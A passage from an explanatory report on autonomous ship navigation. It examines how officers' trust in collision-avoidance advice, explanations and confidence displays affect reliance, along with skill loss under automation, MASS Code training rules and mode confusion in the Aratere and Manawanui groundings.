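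That score is misleading because it counts every mistaken judgement equally. Rejecting sound advice at sea is often harmless if the officer chooses another safe manoeuvre, and may only add a few minutes and use some extra fuel. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), students steered a simulated ship with help from an imperfect adviser. When it correctly advised them to stay on course, students who turned anyway passed about twice as far from the other ship as those who complied. But when it correctly advised a turn, those who rejected the advice passed only about half as far away as those who followed it. The danger therefore depends on what the person does instead, since an officer who cancels a necessary turn and then does nothing leaves the ship heading for a collision.

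A record separated by conditions would help the officer more than a single total. With 50 errors in 10,000 recommendations, a maker could truthfully advertise the system as 99.5 percent reliable. Suppose that 45 of those errors occur among 1,000 recommendations in crowded coastal waters, and the other five among 9,000 in open water. The system is then wrong about once in 22 recommendations near the coast and once in 1,800 offshore. If the officer rejects the same shares of right and wrong recommendations as at first, about 40 percent of the coastal objections are justified, but fewer than 1 percent of the offshore ones. An officer who knew this could examine coastal recommendations more closely, which is what good resolution means in practice.

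### Nineteen navigators with an adviser

*Operationalizing COLREGs in SMART ship navigation* (Weber, Aylward and colleagues, 2022) examined how navigators respond to this kind of advice. The study, at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, tested AIM in a full-size bridge simulator with 19 Swedish navigators. Seven were fourth-year students, and the others included officers, pilots and instructors. In each session, three people took charge of three ships in the same traffic. They sailed three encounters of about 25 minutes each, some with AIM and some without. Before each encounter, they wrote down what they planned to do and what they expected the other ships to do.

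AIM's main suggestion broadly matched the navigator's plan in 40 of 55 cases, though in 23 of these the navigator might have made the same type of manoeuvre later and more sharply. Navigators' expectations of the other ships matched AIM's main suggestion for those ships in just 56 of 110 cases, even though only the type of manoeuvre had to match. But in 42 of 109 cases, navigators were also plainly wrong about what ships with people in command would do. Their own plans usually worked anyway, so a safe passage is weak evidence that the navigator judged the situation correctly.

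It is hard to say who was right when AIM and a navigator disagreed, as one encounter shows. A ship called Alpha was overtaking another, Charlie, with land to starboard, while a third, Bravo, approached head-on from 12 miles away. AIM advised Alpha to turn to port and Bravo to turn to starboard. Together, these turns could have created a new crossing situation. Most navigators on Alpha seem instead to have expected Bravo to turn far enough to leave them room. Weber and colleagues think that AIM's port turn might count as good seamanship at that distance, and that the navigators' solution might break COLREG. With no agreed answer, it would be unfair to count every departure from the advice as undertrust.

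The researchers also judged that AIM had likely influenced what the navigator did in 11 of 29 cases and had not in 16, with two inconclusive. They counted influence as likely when the navigator departed from the original plan and did what AIM suggested. Across all runs, with and without AIM, only seven of 58 manoeuvres bore no resemblance to the plan, so at least some of the 11 were probably adjustments to the plan rather than different manoeuvres. The report gives conflicting accounts of whether the navigators could already see AIM's suggestions when they wrote their plans. If they could, AIM may have influenced the plans too.

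These results measure how much AIM influenced the navigators, but not whether they trusted it when they should have, because the researchers did not set up cases in which AIM was known to be wrong. The 11 changes could have been improvements or mistakes. The simulation also had no wind or current, and AIM received the other ships' transmitted positions instead of radar data, so the navigators had little chance to see how it performed with poor information.

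In the interviews, navigators who disagreed with AIM early in an encounter tended to dismiss it, and some thought it potentially dangerous. Those who had agreed with it at the start were more tolerant of later disagreements. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2024), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, report a similar tendency from other fields. People seem to accept a system's proposals more readily, and respond to them faster, when it processes information in a way compatible with their own thinking. But a system that processes information as an officer does can also make the same mistakes. If both assume that an approaching ship will hold its course, their agreement is not evidence that it will.

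Some disagreements arose simply because AIM's display was unclear. AIM sometimes showed a full circle as an emergency manoeuvre without labelling it as one, so several navigators took it for an ordinary suggestion. Some navigators whose ship had to keep its course and speed were also confused when the screen showed a turn, which was intended as a last resort in case the other ships failed to keep clear. Clearer labels would probably fix both problems.

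### What people report and what they do

The Chalmers navigators liked AIM and praised its ease of use, although they considered it a blunt tool that could not account for the whole traffic situation. None had started with a negative attitude to decision support. Yet in more than half of the cases the researchers examined, the navigators showed no sign of having followed it. Measuring reliance requires a record of what people do, because questionnaires and interviews measure only stated trust.

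In an experiment with 72 students, Pharmer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.45 between trust and following the advice. Squared, that is about 0.2, so differences in trust accounted for only about a fifth of the differences in behaviour. They also cite a meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens in which people who trusted automation more did not reliably depend on it more. A shipping company that asked its officers whether they trusted a system would learn little about how often they checked it.

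Seafarers gave cautious answers in a survey by Jirak and colleagues (2026), *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*. Professionals and students were recruited through the Antwerp Maritime Academy and its alumni network, and about half of the 66 who completed the survey were captains or officers of the watch. They looked at still images of a simple encounter and a crowded one, first without help and then with an assistant's decision and an indication of what had influenced it. Their trust scores were practically the same for the two encounters. The typical respondent was neutral on statements expressing trust in the assistant and disagreed somewhat that it had changed their intended action.

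This result doesn't show whether respondents trusted the assistant too little or the right amount. The assistant's advice was always correct and respondents' own judgements generally matched the expected answers, so most had no reason to change their minds and nobody had a wrong recommendation to reject. Only 66 of the 166 people who opened the survey completed it, and its still images put nobody under pressure. Trust did not differ significantly by age or experience, but the groups were too small to rule out differences.

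The written comments show that respondents were well aware of the danger of automation bias. One feared that the officer of the watch "would stop thinking by himself." Others pointed out that faulty sensors or interference with satellite positioning could produce wrong advice. People who know these risks can still accept a bad recommendation on a busy night.

### Whether explanations help

A common remedy is to show officers more of the basis for a recommendation, in keeping with the MASS Code's requirement that supervisors understand a system's outputs. Researchers often distinguish transparency, which covers what the system perceives and plans to do, from explanation, which covers why.

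In their review of 100 studies, Zhang and colleagues argue that transparency helps people calibrate their trust and can prevent misunderstandings. They searched four databases for work published from 2015 to March 2025, found 213 records and removed duplicates and papers outside their scope. They propose an interface that varies what it explains, and when, according to the operator's state. The review is a useful overview of the field, but none of the four contributions it lists estimates how much explanations change what people accept or reject.

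Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024), in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance*, tested part of the claim by having 34 navigators interpret displays from an autonomous collision and grounding avoidance system in 16 traffic situations. Four versions of the display differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs. The project had also drawn on observations and interviews with 11 navigators and design workshops with five, according to Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*.

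Greater transparency improved the navigators' situational awareness without increasing their mental workload. Complex traffic reduced their awareness and increased their workload, but transparency offset the loss of awareness. However, navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions when the display included its reasoning. The extra time may not matter twenty minutes before two ships meet, but it could matter a great deal if the officer has one minute to decide. The researchers advise care with time-critical uses.

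The finding about workload may not apply everywhere. When the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory tested 24 army aviators on several simultaneous tasks, as an officer often faces on a busy bridge, transparent displays increased their workload.

A system can give officers less to read by explaining only the most important difference between two choices. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that answers questions such as "why turn to starboard instead of slowing down?" The collision-avoidance system behind it gives each possible manoeuvre separate penalties for collision risk, for breaking COLREG, and for changing course or speed, then chooses the manoeuvre with the lowest total. The program compares that manoeuvre with an alternative, finds the penalty that is lower by the largest amount, and displays that difference in words.

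Suppose that holding course carries a penalty of 80 for collision risk and none for leaving the route, while a starboard turn carries penalties of 10 and 15. The system would choose the turn because its total penalty is 25 rather than 80. The turn's biggest advantage is lower collision risk, so the explanation would mention the greater passing distance and leave out the detour.

Four experienced officers watched videos of four encounters, accompanied by these explanations, and decided whether to accept each proposed manoeuvre. All four accepted the first two. In the third, with two vessels approaching head-on, three declined because they wanted to talk to the other ships and choose a manoeuvre that broke a COLREG rule. One declined the fourth. The officers found the explanations useful for understanding the system but were less certain that the explanations contained enough information for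 a decision. Their answers also suggested that reading the explanations added to their workload. One officer hardly read the explanation in a simple encounter because the route on the map was clear enough, while another thought explanations could save time in complex encounters.

Jose and colleagues tested a design but had no comparison group making the same decisions without explanations, so their study does not show whether the explanations helped officers decide what to accept. The three refusals show that officers can understand a proposal and still reject it, but the officers might have refused even without an explanation.

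An explanation of this kind also can't reveal a vessel that the system has missed. The program derives the explanation from the same costs it uses to choose the manoeuvre, and an undetected fishing boat adds nothing to the cost of any route. The officer would see a sensible reason for turning towards the boat. A display of everything the system has detected would be more useful, because the officer could compare it with the view outside and notice that the boat is missing.

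An experiment with 131 students suggests that people may not make that comparison. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), the students chose between uninhabited vehicles for 200 missions, helped by a program whose advice was wrong a quarter of the time. For half of the missions, the display showed which factors the program had used, so an attentive student could spot one it had missed. With this display, students accepted more of the right advice, decided faster, reported less workload and trusted the program more, but they were no better at rejecting wrong advice.

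The students did distinguish right from wrong advice better overall, because they accepted more of the right advice and no more of the wrong. Transparency therefore reduced disuse but left misuse unchanged. On a ship, that would save the company time and fuel, but it would not stop more of the errors that an officer is there to catch. The participants were students choosing vehicles, and an experienced officer may know better what should be on the screen. Van de Merwe's experiment did involve navigators, but it tested whether they understood the system, not whether they rejected wrong advice.

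Explaining a system before people use it might work better. Pharmer and colleagues told their students which factors the adviser considered, including two simplified collision rules. These students followed more of the adviser's correct turn recommendations than students in an earlier experiment (72 percent instead of 66) and fewer of the wrong ones (68 percent instead of 85). Both are improvements, but they come from comparing separate experiments, and the researchers had also changed how the adviser worked. The students still accepted wrong turns almost as often as right ones.

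The benefits of transparency may not carry over to systems that act by themselves. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* describes three experiments on the automation of industrial processes. Transparency helped in the first two, where the automation controlled individual components, but did not show the same benefit in the third, where the automation carried out whole procedures. A system that plans and steers a ship around traffic has more in common with the automation in the third experiment.

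### Showing uncertainty, practising failures and running in parallel

A system could also display a confidence level for each recommendation. In the experiment with uninhabited vehicles, some students saw recommendations labelled "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which meant 90 or 60 percent. When confidence was lower, they rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the right advice, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

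Pharmer and colleagues also found no benefit in a second experiment, with 56 students. Those who saw a confidence figure accepted 61 percent of the wrong turns, compared with 51 percent for those who didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. But the figures didn't match the adviser's accuracy. On difficult encounters it showed 65 to 69 percent confidence and was right 59 percent of the time. On easy ones it showed 75 to 80 percent and was always right. A turn counted as wrong if it had the worse combined score for safety, delay and rule-following. Students who accepted wrong turns passed farther from the other ship on average than those who rejected them, so the acceptance rates are a poor measure of danger.

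Pilots did benefit from confidence information in an older experiment on aircraft icing, described in the uninhabited-vehicle paper. McGuirl and Sarter found that pilots who saw updated confidence information were less prone to automation bias. But low-confidence advice was right only a quarter of the time, so pilots could do well by rejecting all the low-confidence advice. A confidence figure seems most useful when it separates good advice sharply from bad. On a ship, a specific warning might be better still, such as a report that the camera and the radar disagree about an object to starboard, because the officer would know where to look.

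Simulator training could give officers practice with system errors that rarely occur at sea. If a system makes ten recommendations a day and one in 200 is wrong, an officer would encounter an error about every 20 days on board and might not recognize it. A simulator could present ten errors in an afternoon. Several of the Chalmers navigators wanted training in what AIM does badly as well as what it does well.

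But seeing errors isn't enough to make people good at catching them. Pharmer's students received feedback after every encounter and met far more errors than an officer would, yet in both experiments they accepted more than half of the wrong advice. Training would probably have to teach the conditions in which errors occur, such as a small boat with a weak echo or a ship about to turn for a harbour entrance. But an officer who has just seen ten failures in an afternoon of training might begin to reject good advice on the ship, where errors are much rarer.

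Owners can also run a system in parallel with the crew before giving it control. The system processes the real traffic and records what it would have done, while the officer navigates without it. Lloyd's Register assessed Orca AI's watchkeeping aid in a similar way, although the crew could see the aid's output. Computer Weekly reports that the assessor compared the aid with established navigation references, using precision and recall as well as the crew's opinions. Precision is the share of reported objects that are there, and recall is the share of real objects that the system reports. Recall matters more when the concern is a missed fishing boat, but calculating it requires someone to know that the boat was there.

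A fleet can collect evidence much faster than one officer. If 20 ships each produced ten recommendations a day, the fleet would have 3,000 in 15 days. If none were wrong, the owner could be fairly confident that the error rate in similar conditions was below about one in 1,000. That would be weak evidence about fog or crowded straits unless the trial included enough of both. The owner could then give officers separate results for each type of water and weather.

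When the system runs in parallel with the officer, its manoeuvres are harder to judge than its detections. The ship follows the officer's course, so nobody sees how other vessels would have responded to the system's course. A simulator could replay the encounter, but its programmers would have to guess what the other ships would do. Experienced navigators could review the disagreements, although the encounter between Alpha, Bravo and Charlie suggests that they would not always agree. The results also apply only to the software version tested. An officer returning from leave after an update could find the same screen and buttons on a system with different weaknesses.

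## Loss of skill under continuous automation

An officer has to be able to work out the right turn to notice when the system makes a wrong one. Officers learn to do this by dealing with traffic themselves, and they lose most of that practice when a system avoids collisions for them for months. How much their skill declines is uncertain. The simulator studies of Wärtsilä's AIM, of transparent displays and of supervising several vessels tested people over minutes or hours. None compared the same officers before and after a long period with an autonomous navigation system, so studies of pilots and doctors have to serve as a rough guide.

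### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. This usually includes taking over when something goes wrong, by which time the process is probably already behaving strangely. The operator therefore has to deal with the hardest cases, which require more skill than usual, but is likely to have less skill after spending nearly all of the working day watching the machine handle the easy ones.

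Bainbridge wrote mainly about process plants, where an operator might have to bring a temperature to a new level. Experienced operators do this with a few well-judged actions, while beginners overshoot and make the temperature oscillate around the target. She argued that the sense of how much to do, and when, fades without use, so an expert who has only monitored for a long time may perform like a beginner. A ship's officer who has lost this skill might put the rudder over too far, swing past the intended heading and then overcorrect. The officer would also find it hard to tell whether a fault or the clumsy steering was making the ship behave oddly.

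Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when people rarely use it. People learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and classroom teaching without practice is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time depended on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills.

Her argument also applies to decision support, because people who follow a computer's advice get no practice working out the answer. An officer who accepts every recommended turn may gradually lose the judgement needed to use their authority to refuse one.

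The less often operators have to intervene, the more training they may need, because ordinary work no longer gives them any practice. A shipowner who buys a very reliable system to save on crew may have to spend part of the saving on simulators.

Bainbridge's paper is a short argument that draws on earlier studies, and it gives no rate at which skills fade. Some skills probably last much longer than others.

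### Handling, judgement and skills never learned

Handling is the skill of moving the ship, including knowing how much rudder to use, how early to slow down, and how far the wind will push the bow. Judgement is deciding what the ship should do, which includes working out which vessels matter, what they are likely to do next, and when a doubtful situation calls for action. Both skills can fade in an experienced officer, and a junior officer who starts on a highly automated ship may never acquire either.

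An officer taking over from an autonomous navigation system needs judgement most. In open water the officer seldom has to steer by hand, since the autopilot can usually carry out a new heading. Setting the 40-degree turn in the crossing encounter would take a few seconds. It is harder to know that 40 degrees is enough, that no small boat lies to starboard and that the other ship will hold its course. Autopilots took over most open-water steering long ago, so a collision-avoidance system removes little handling practice there, but it does remove practice in deciding. Handling becomes more important in a narrow channel or after an engine failure, when a badly executed turn can put the ship aground even if the decision was right.

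Continuous automation can greatly reduce an officer's practice. As an invented example, suppose an officer spends 240 days a year at sea and decides how to deal with five other vessels a day, or 1,200 a year. If a system handles 95 percent of these encounters, the officer handles 60 a year and would need 20 years to make as many decisions as an officer on a conventional ship makes in one. The 60 would probably include the hardest encounters, because the system is most likely to hand those back. An officer can also learn by following what the system does, but only with a kind of attention that is hard to keep up over a long watch.

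An experienced officer who is out of practice can refresh old skills, but a junior officer may never have learned them. In time, the masters who train junior officers will have learned on automated ships themselves. The effect on safety could take many years to appear, because as long as most officers come from conventional ships, the skills they learned there will improve an automated fleet's accident record.

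### Airline pilots without their usual automation

Handling skill and judgement may also fade at different speeds. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. All had trained thoroughly in flying without an autopilot or a flight director (a display that shows which control movements to make), but only two still practised this even occasionally.

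The pilots' handling had held up fairly well. When they flew the arrival by hand without the flight director, they strayed significantly from 1 of 48 assigned courses, 7 of 48 speeds and 5 of 48 altitudes. With the autopilot, the figures were 0, 4 and 1, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference. The pilots had more trouble when they had to break off a landing and climb away, a busier phase of flight. In one of the two hand-flown conditions, they strayed from 12 of 32 assigned speeds.

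The pilots did much worse at navigating without the flight management computer, which normally follows the route for them. None of them kept up this skill. Only one of the 16 completed the arrival, the approach and the climb away without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and three descended below the published minimum altitude. They had lost track of where the aircraft was and what came next, even though nearly all could still operate the older radio navigation equipment.

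Casner and colleagues also switched off the cockpit's failure warnings and introduced faults. When an altimeter gave a false reading, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but the five who did not check the other altimeters all strayed from their assigned altitude. On the Royal Majesty, the second officer similarly acknowledged a lookout's warning but did not check the ship's position another way.

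If officers are like these pilots, their ability to steer will outlast their ability to keep track of traffic. But Casner and colleagues had no earlier measurements of the same pilots, so they could not show how much skill, if any, the pilots had lost. The navigation tasks may also have been harder than the flying tasks. The pilots had also practised hand-flying more, since 11 of them at least sometimes switched off the autopilot and followed the flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. These pilots may have lost skill by not following the automation closely, or may always have been worse navigators.

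Casner and colleagues describe an older experiment, reported in 1971, in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency and compared their skills before and after four months without flying. Hand-eye skills lasted well, but the pilots became significantly worse at tasks such as recalling procedures and picturing the aircraft's position. Those pilots had stopped flying altogether, whereas an officer who supervises a system still sees traffic every day.

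In both experiments, the pilots had first learned to fly by hand. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold if future training puts less emphasis on manual flying. The good result for handling therefore may not apply to junior officers who learn on automated ships.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

Doctors who perform colonoscopies look for adenomas, growths that can develop into bowel cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting growths in late 2021. The doctors then used the system on some days and worked without it on others. In roughly the three months before the change, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they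 found at least one in 22.4 percent of the 648 examinations done without AI, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The AI system may not have caused the drop. The patients in the two periods differed somewhat in age and sex. The researchers still found an association after adjusting for this, but Zhou (2025), a gastroenterologist at Stanford, thinks in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that other differences between the groups probably remain. Zhou also notes that the study has no data on how long the doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, when they do much of their searching. The centres carried out 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, with and without AI. If busier doctors spent less time on each patient, they could have missed more adenomas even if their skills had not declined.

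Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that these doctors had built up over an average of 27.6 years. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who were used to AI became less motivated and less focused without it, which would be a change of habit more than a loss of ability.

Before AI was introduced, the Polish doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of examinations. Afterward, they found them in 25.3 percent of examinations with AI and 22.4 percent without it. The last two figures alone suggest that the system helped, but the doctors did no better with it than they had before it arrived. Similarly, a shipowner who compared watches with and without a system only after installing it could mistake a decline in officers' unaided work for a benefit of the system.

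A longer study by Okumura and colleagues suggests the opposite. It followed 53 endoscopists over three years and 4,712 colonoscopies, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). In examinations without AI, doctors who already found adenomas in at least 25 percent of patients continued to improve, while those below that rate showed no significant change. The study is better evidence about long-term effects, but it comes from a single centre and did not include beginners as a separate group. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, acknowledges that the research team included developers of the AI system. It attributes the Polish decline especially to less experienced doctors, although every doctor in the Polish study had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

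Finding an adenoma on a screen is more like a lookout's work than like deciding how to pass another ship. The doctors also kept control of the instrument throughout. An officer whose ship is under continuous automated control gives up more of the task than the doctors did, so an owner can't use either result to predict how much skill officers will lose.

### Whether recorded encounters can raise skill

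The stronger doctors in Okumura's study may have improved because the system showed them growths they would have missed. Some shipping managers believe recordings can teach officers in a similar way. At Seaspan, Torsten Pedersen's team used data from Orca AI's watchkeeping aid to study how captains manoeuvred on arrival and departure, and gave them feedback. The Maritime Executive reports that the team saw immediate safety improvements. The team also recognised captains who did exceptionally well, and used the data in discussions with local pilots, whose decisions accounted for some of the risky patterns.

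This is plausible because officers get little clear feedback from ordinary watchkeeping. With a recording, an officer can see how closely the ship passed another and compare that with what a colleague did in the same channel.

The evidence is thin, though. The account gives no figures, and Pedersen, who now works for CMA CGM, is the only manager it quotes from either company. Orca AI's aid also can't steer, so Seaspan's captains were still making the decisions that the recordings helped them improve. On a ship whose system makes the turns, a recording would mostly show what the system did.

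An owner with 40 ships could test the claim by choosing 20 at random and giving their officers feedback for six months while the other 20 ships waited. Independent assessors could test officers from both groups in a simulator, without the aid, before the trial, at the end and again six months later. Without random selection, feedback could seem to cause improvement that would have happened anyway, because captains singled out after a bad month usually do better the next. The simulator tests are needed because captains who know the company is watching may keep wider distances without judging traffic any better. To learn whether feedback can make up for lost practice, the owner would have to repeat the trial on ships where the system makes the turns.

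### What the MASS Code requires of training

IMO expects crews to be "always able and prepared" to take over, but the chapter on manning and training in its Code mostly covers how people first qualify rather than how they keep their skills. Under section 14.4.1, crew on board should have the usual STCW qualifications and extra training on the ship's autonomous systems, with evidence that they can operate the ship as their duties require. Under section 14.4.2, remote operators should be qualified at least to the STCW level, train in remote operations and become familiar with each ship they work on. Where a ship uses a remote operations centre, the crew and the remote operators should practise emergencies and system failures together.

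Chapter 14 sets no minimum amount of manual practice and no regular test of whether an officer can still navigate without the system. It calls for watchkeeping duties that keep people attentive but does not explain how to design them.

The STCW level is a sensible minimum, because a remote operator who takes over has to judge the same traffic as an officer on the bridge. Today's operators can meet it with experience they gained navigating ships from on board. If crewed ships employ fewer junior officers, future operators will have to get that experience elsewhere, or they will hold the same certificate with much less practice.

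Section 14.5.1 concerns people who are already qualified. Officers have to renew their STCW certificates every five years, commonly by showing at least 12 months of sea service in that time. An administration may accept experience in a remote operations centre as equivalent. Some of that experience could consist largely of watching summaries. Krogness describes a project in which the shore crew normally sees only the most critical information about several ships and gets a full overview when one needs help. An operator in such a centre could renew a certificate after five years without having judged much traffic.

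An operator who looks after several ships might deal with more problems in a month than a bridge officer meets in a year. The Code permits but does not require administrations to accept remote experience, so an administration could insist on a log of takeovers that recorded the traffic and what the operator did. But even a busy operator would miss some of what officers learn aboard. Zghyer, Ostnes and Halse observe in *Is Full-autonomy the Way to Go Towards Maximizing the Ocean Potentials?* that moving ashore changes what operators feel and sense on duty, and a screen is a poor way to learn how a ship behaves in heavy seas.

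Ordinary sea service has a similar weakness. The 12-month rule counts time in the job, so an officer whose system handled nearly every encounter can renew a certificate on the same terms as an officer who handled them all personally.

### Manual watches, drills and tests

Bainbridge suggested that operators could control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was unrealistic. At sea, the practice would have to include judgement, because an officer who steers by hand along the system's recommended course practises only handling. Similarly, Casner and colleagues think that flying by hand while following the flight director probably isn't enough to keep pilots' instrument skills sharp. On a manual watch, the officer should therefore decide on each manoeuvre with the recommendation hidden. The system could stay on in the background and sound an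 alarm if danger developed.

In the earlier example, an officer who handled every encounter on one watch in five would make 288 decisions a year instead of 60. The manual watches would account for 240 of these, and encounters that the system handed back on the other watches would account for 48. An owner would have to schedule the manual watches in waters where a mistake leaves time to recover. The benefit to the officer's skill may be limited. The Polish doctors regularly worked without AI, and if their decline was real, that practice did not prevent it.

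Officers may welcome manual watches. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual. She thought that skill gave people confidence that they could take over, and that it affected their standing at work.

Simulator drills can give officers the difficult cases they won't meet on a manual watch in quiet waters, and the drills need not be expensive. Bainbridge thought that a very simple simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, and that only fast, accurate reactions required a realistic one. Officers could practise much of their traffic judgement on a laptop and use the full-size bridge simulator for ship handling and emergencies.

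The drills would have to vary, however. In Casner's experiment, pilots who had practised puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better with the faults than those who hadn't. The researchers suggest that the training may have covered only a few familiar failures. An annual drill that always simulated the loss of satellite position would mainly teach officers to recognise the drill. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies. On a bridge, these might include slowing down to gain time and checking the position against an independent source.

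It is harder to say how often officers should practise. The pilots in the 1971 experiment had lost some of their skill after four months. That figure doesn't apply directly to officers who see traffic every day, but it suggests that a check every five years would be far too infrequent.

Regular tests of officers working without the system can show how much skill they are losing and whether one manual watch in five is enough to stop the loss. These tests are especially useful if the first takes place before installation. An owner could then repeat them every six months, using different encounters of similar difficulty. People tend to improve as they get used to a test, so officers on ships without the system should take the same tests for comparison.

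A good score would not prove that an officer works well on an ordinary night. If Budzyń and colleagues are right that the doctors became less focused, an officer with the same problem could do well in front of an examiner and still keep a careless watch at sea. Recordings of manual watches would be more likely to reveal such carelessness. These measures cost money, and unless administrations make them a condition of a ship's certificate, an owner who pays for them will compete with owners who don't.

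## Knowing which controls are live, and taking over

A modern bridge often has several controls for the same rudder or propeller, but normally only one is live. The others may still move when someone pushes them, but they have no effect, however well practised the officer is. The New Zealand ferry Aratere had five steering controls: a console on each wing of the bridge, a pilot console and a wheel in the centre, and the autopilot.

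Mode confusion means believing a system is in one mode when it is in another. An officer who thinks the autopilot is off may turn the wheel, see no response and conclude that the steering has failed. The officer may then take steps that would make sense if the steering had failed but are useless because it still works. The same can happen if the officer is wrong about which console is live.

### The steps of a takeover

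Suppose an autonomous navigation system turns a ship towards a fishing boat it has not detected. The officer of the watch has to notice the boat, identify the active mode, go to the right control position, disengage the system, order a turn, and confirm that the rudder and engines respond.

An officer may fail to notice a boat through inattention or misplaced trust, or may see it and assume that the system has detected it too.

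To identify the mode, the officer needs to know what the system controls. It may be steering while a person sets the speed, or it may control both. The officer may remember choosing manual steering but forget changing back, or a colleague may have changed the mode without saying so. A display can also mislead the officer if it shows the mode last selected instead of the one in force.

The nearest controls may not be live, and the ones that are may be on the other side of the bridge. When several people are present, each may think someone else is steering. Disengaging the system may require holding a button down, involving a second person or meeting a condition that nobody remembers. Disengaging it may also release the rudder but leave the engines under automatic control.

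Even after the officer takes control, the rudder can receive the wrong order. If someone left the wheel hard over during an earlier attempt to take control, the rudder will swing as soon as the transfer succeeds. A large ship also takes time to start turning, so an officer who watches only the bow may think the rudder hasn't moved and order more. The rudder indicator shows the movement sooner, provided it displays the rudder's actual angle and not just the angle ordered.

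If the ship doesn't respond, the officer should check the mode again before treating the problem as a breakdown. Checking takes a moment, and a wrong diagnosis can use up all the time left.

### Aratere, 2024

A crew can know which mode the ship is in and still fail to take over. The ferry Aratere left Picton for Wellington on the evening of 21 June 2024 with 48 people on board. The account in *Maritime inquiry MO-2024-204 Passenger and freight ferry Aratere Grounding Titoki Bay, Picton* (2026), by New Zealand's Transport Accident Investigation Commission (TAIC), begins with the person conducting the ship pressing "execute" and expecting the autopilot to make a programmed turn of 3 degrees to starboard. But the ship had already passed the point for that turn, so the autopilot began the next one, a turn of 34 degrees that took the ferry towards the shore.

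The night master noticed about 31 seconds later. The helmsman, the officer of the watch and the night master each pressed the takeover button and turned the wheel hard to port, without effect, according to TAIC's *Interim factual report grounding Interislander ferry Aratere*. The month before, the operator had installed new steering controls that transferred control only if the rudder orders at the two consoles agreed to within 2 degrees, or if somebody held the button down for five seconds. The crew had no training in either feature. Their natural reaction to the danger, turning the wheel to port, helped to block the transfer because the autopilot was ordering starboard rudder and the two orders moved further apart.

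At 21:27:43, with the ferry making 13 knots, the night master put both engines full astern. The Otago Daily Times' *Aratere grounding began with autopilot mistake* reports that one propeller took 21 seconds to begin turning astern and the other took 38. Manual steering came back at 21:28:06, and the ferry grounded 44 seconds later.

Aratere had made 83 crossings with the new controls by then. When a crew takes over on a straight course, the rudder is usually near the middle, so the two orders would probably have matched closely enough that nobody learned they had to. Routine use can therefore hide a condition that matters only in an emergency. The managers ashore did not know about the five-second function either, according to 1News' *Aratere crew not fully trained in new steering system before grounding* (2026). TAIC found that nobody had systematically compared the old and new controls,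 and that no project manager had overall responsibility for the change. It advises operators to identify every functional difference when they replace safety-critical equipment, and to train crews on those differences.

### HMNZS Manawanui, 2024

The Manawanui and John S. McCain accidents are evidence of how crews lose track of which controls are live. The MASS Code doesn't cover naval ships like these, and neither accident involved a system that avoids traffic.

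On 5 October 2024, the New Zealand naval ship Manawanui was surveying the sea near a reef off Samoa. It steered by swivelling two propeller units called azimuth thrusters. The crew switched between autopilot and manual control, which the navy calls "in hand", as they moved between survey lines. The times below come from the bridge recorder, as given in the New Zealand Defence Force (NZDF) report *Court of Inquiry*.

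| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18:13:08 | The ship goes into autopilot, heading towards land |
| 18:14:47 | The officer of the watch moves the thruster controls to turn to starboard, but the thrusters don't follow |
| 18:15:20 | An electronic chart alarm starts, and nobody comments on it |
| 18:15:57 | The officer reports "no steering to starboard" |
| 18:16:43 | The officer orders the thrusters astern |
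| 18:17:00 | Ordered power reaches 100 percent, with the thrusters still driving ahead |
| 18:17:20 | The commanding officer reaches the bridge |
| 18:17:59 | The ship first strikes the reef, at about 10.7 knots |
| 18:27:40 | The crew disengages the autopilot and regains full control of the thrusters |

The officer tried to turn only 99 seconds after the ship went into autopilot, so this mistake can happen without a long, dull watch. During that time, the officer and the supervisor discussed machinery breakdown drills. As the officer demanded more power, the ship sped up from about 6 knots, apparently because the thrusters received the extra power while still pointing ahead.

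The Court found no evidence of a power loss or a steering failure. It concluded that the crew had lost awareness of the autopilot and had mistaken its effects for a thruster fault. The bridge's emergency card for a thruster fault would still have helped, because its first step was to switch from autopilot to manual control, but nobody followed it. Nearly ten minutes after the ship first struck, somebody asked about switching out of automatic, and the autopilot was off about six seconds later. By then the ship was stranded. Everyone abandoned it safely, and it later caught fire, capsized and sank.

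The Court put much of the blame on training. The officer of the watch held the navy's endorsement for the ship, which certifies that an officer understands its systems and handling, but had not completed the courses required for it. The supervisor lacked the endorsement and had not finished all the thruster training. The commanding officer also lacked the required endorsement. The Court recommended that the navy set minimum qualifications for every position, establish a syllabus and assessment for each endorsement, and check qualifications before posting anyone to a ship.

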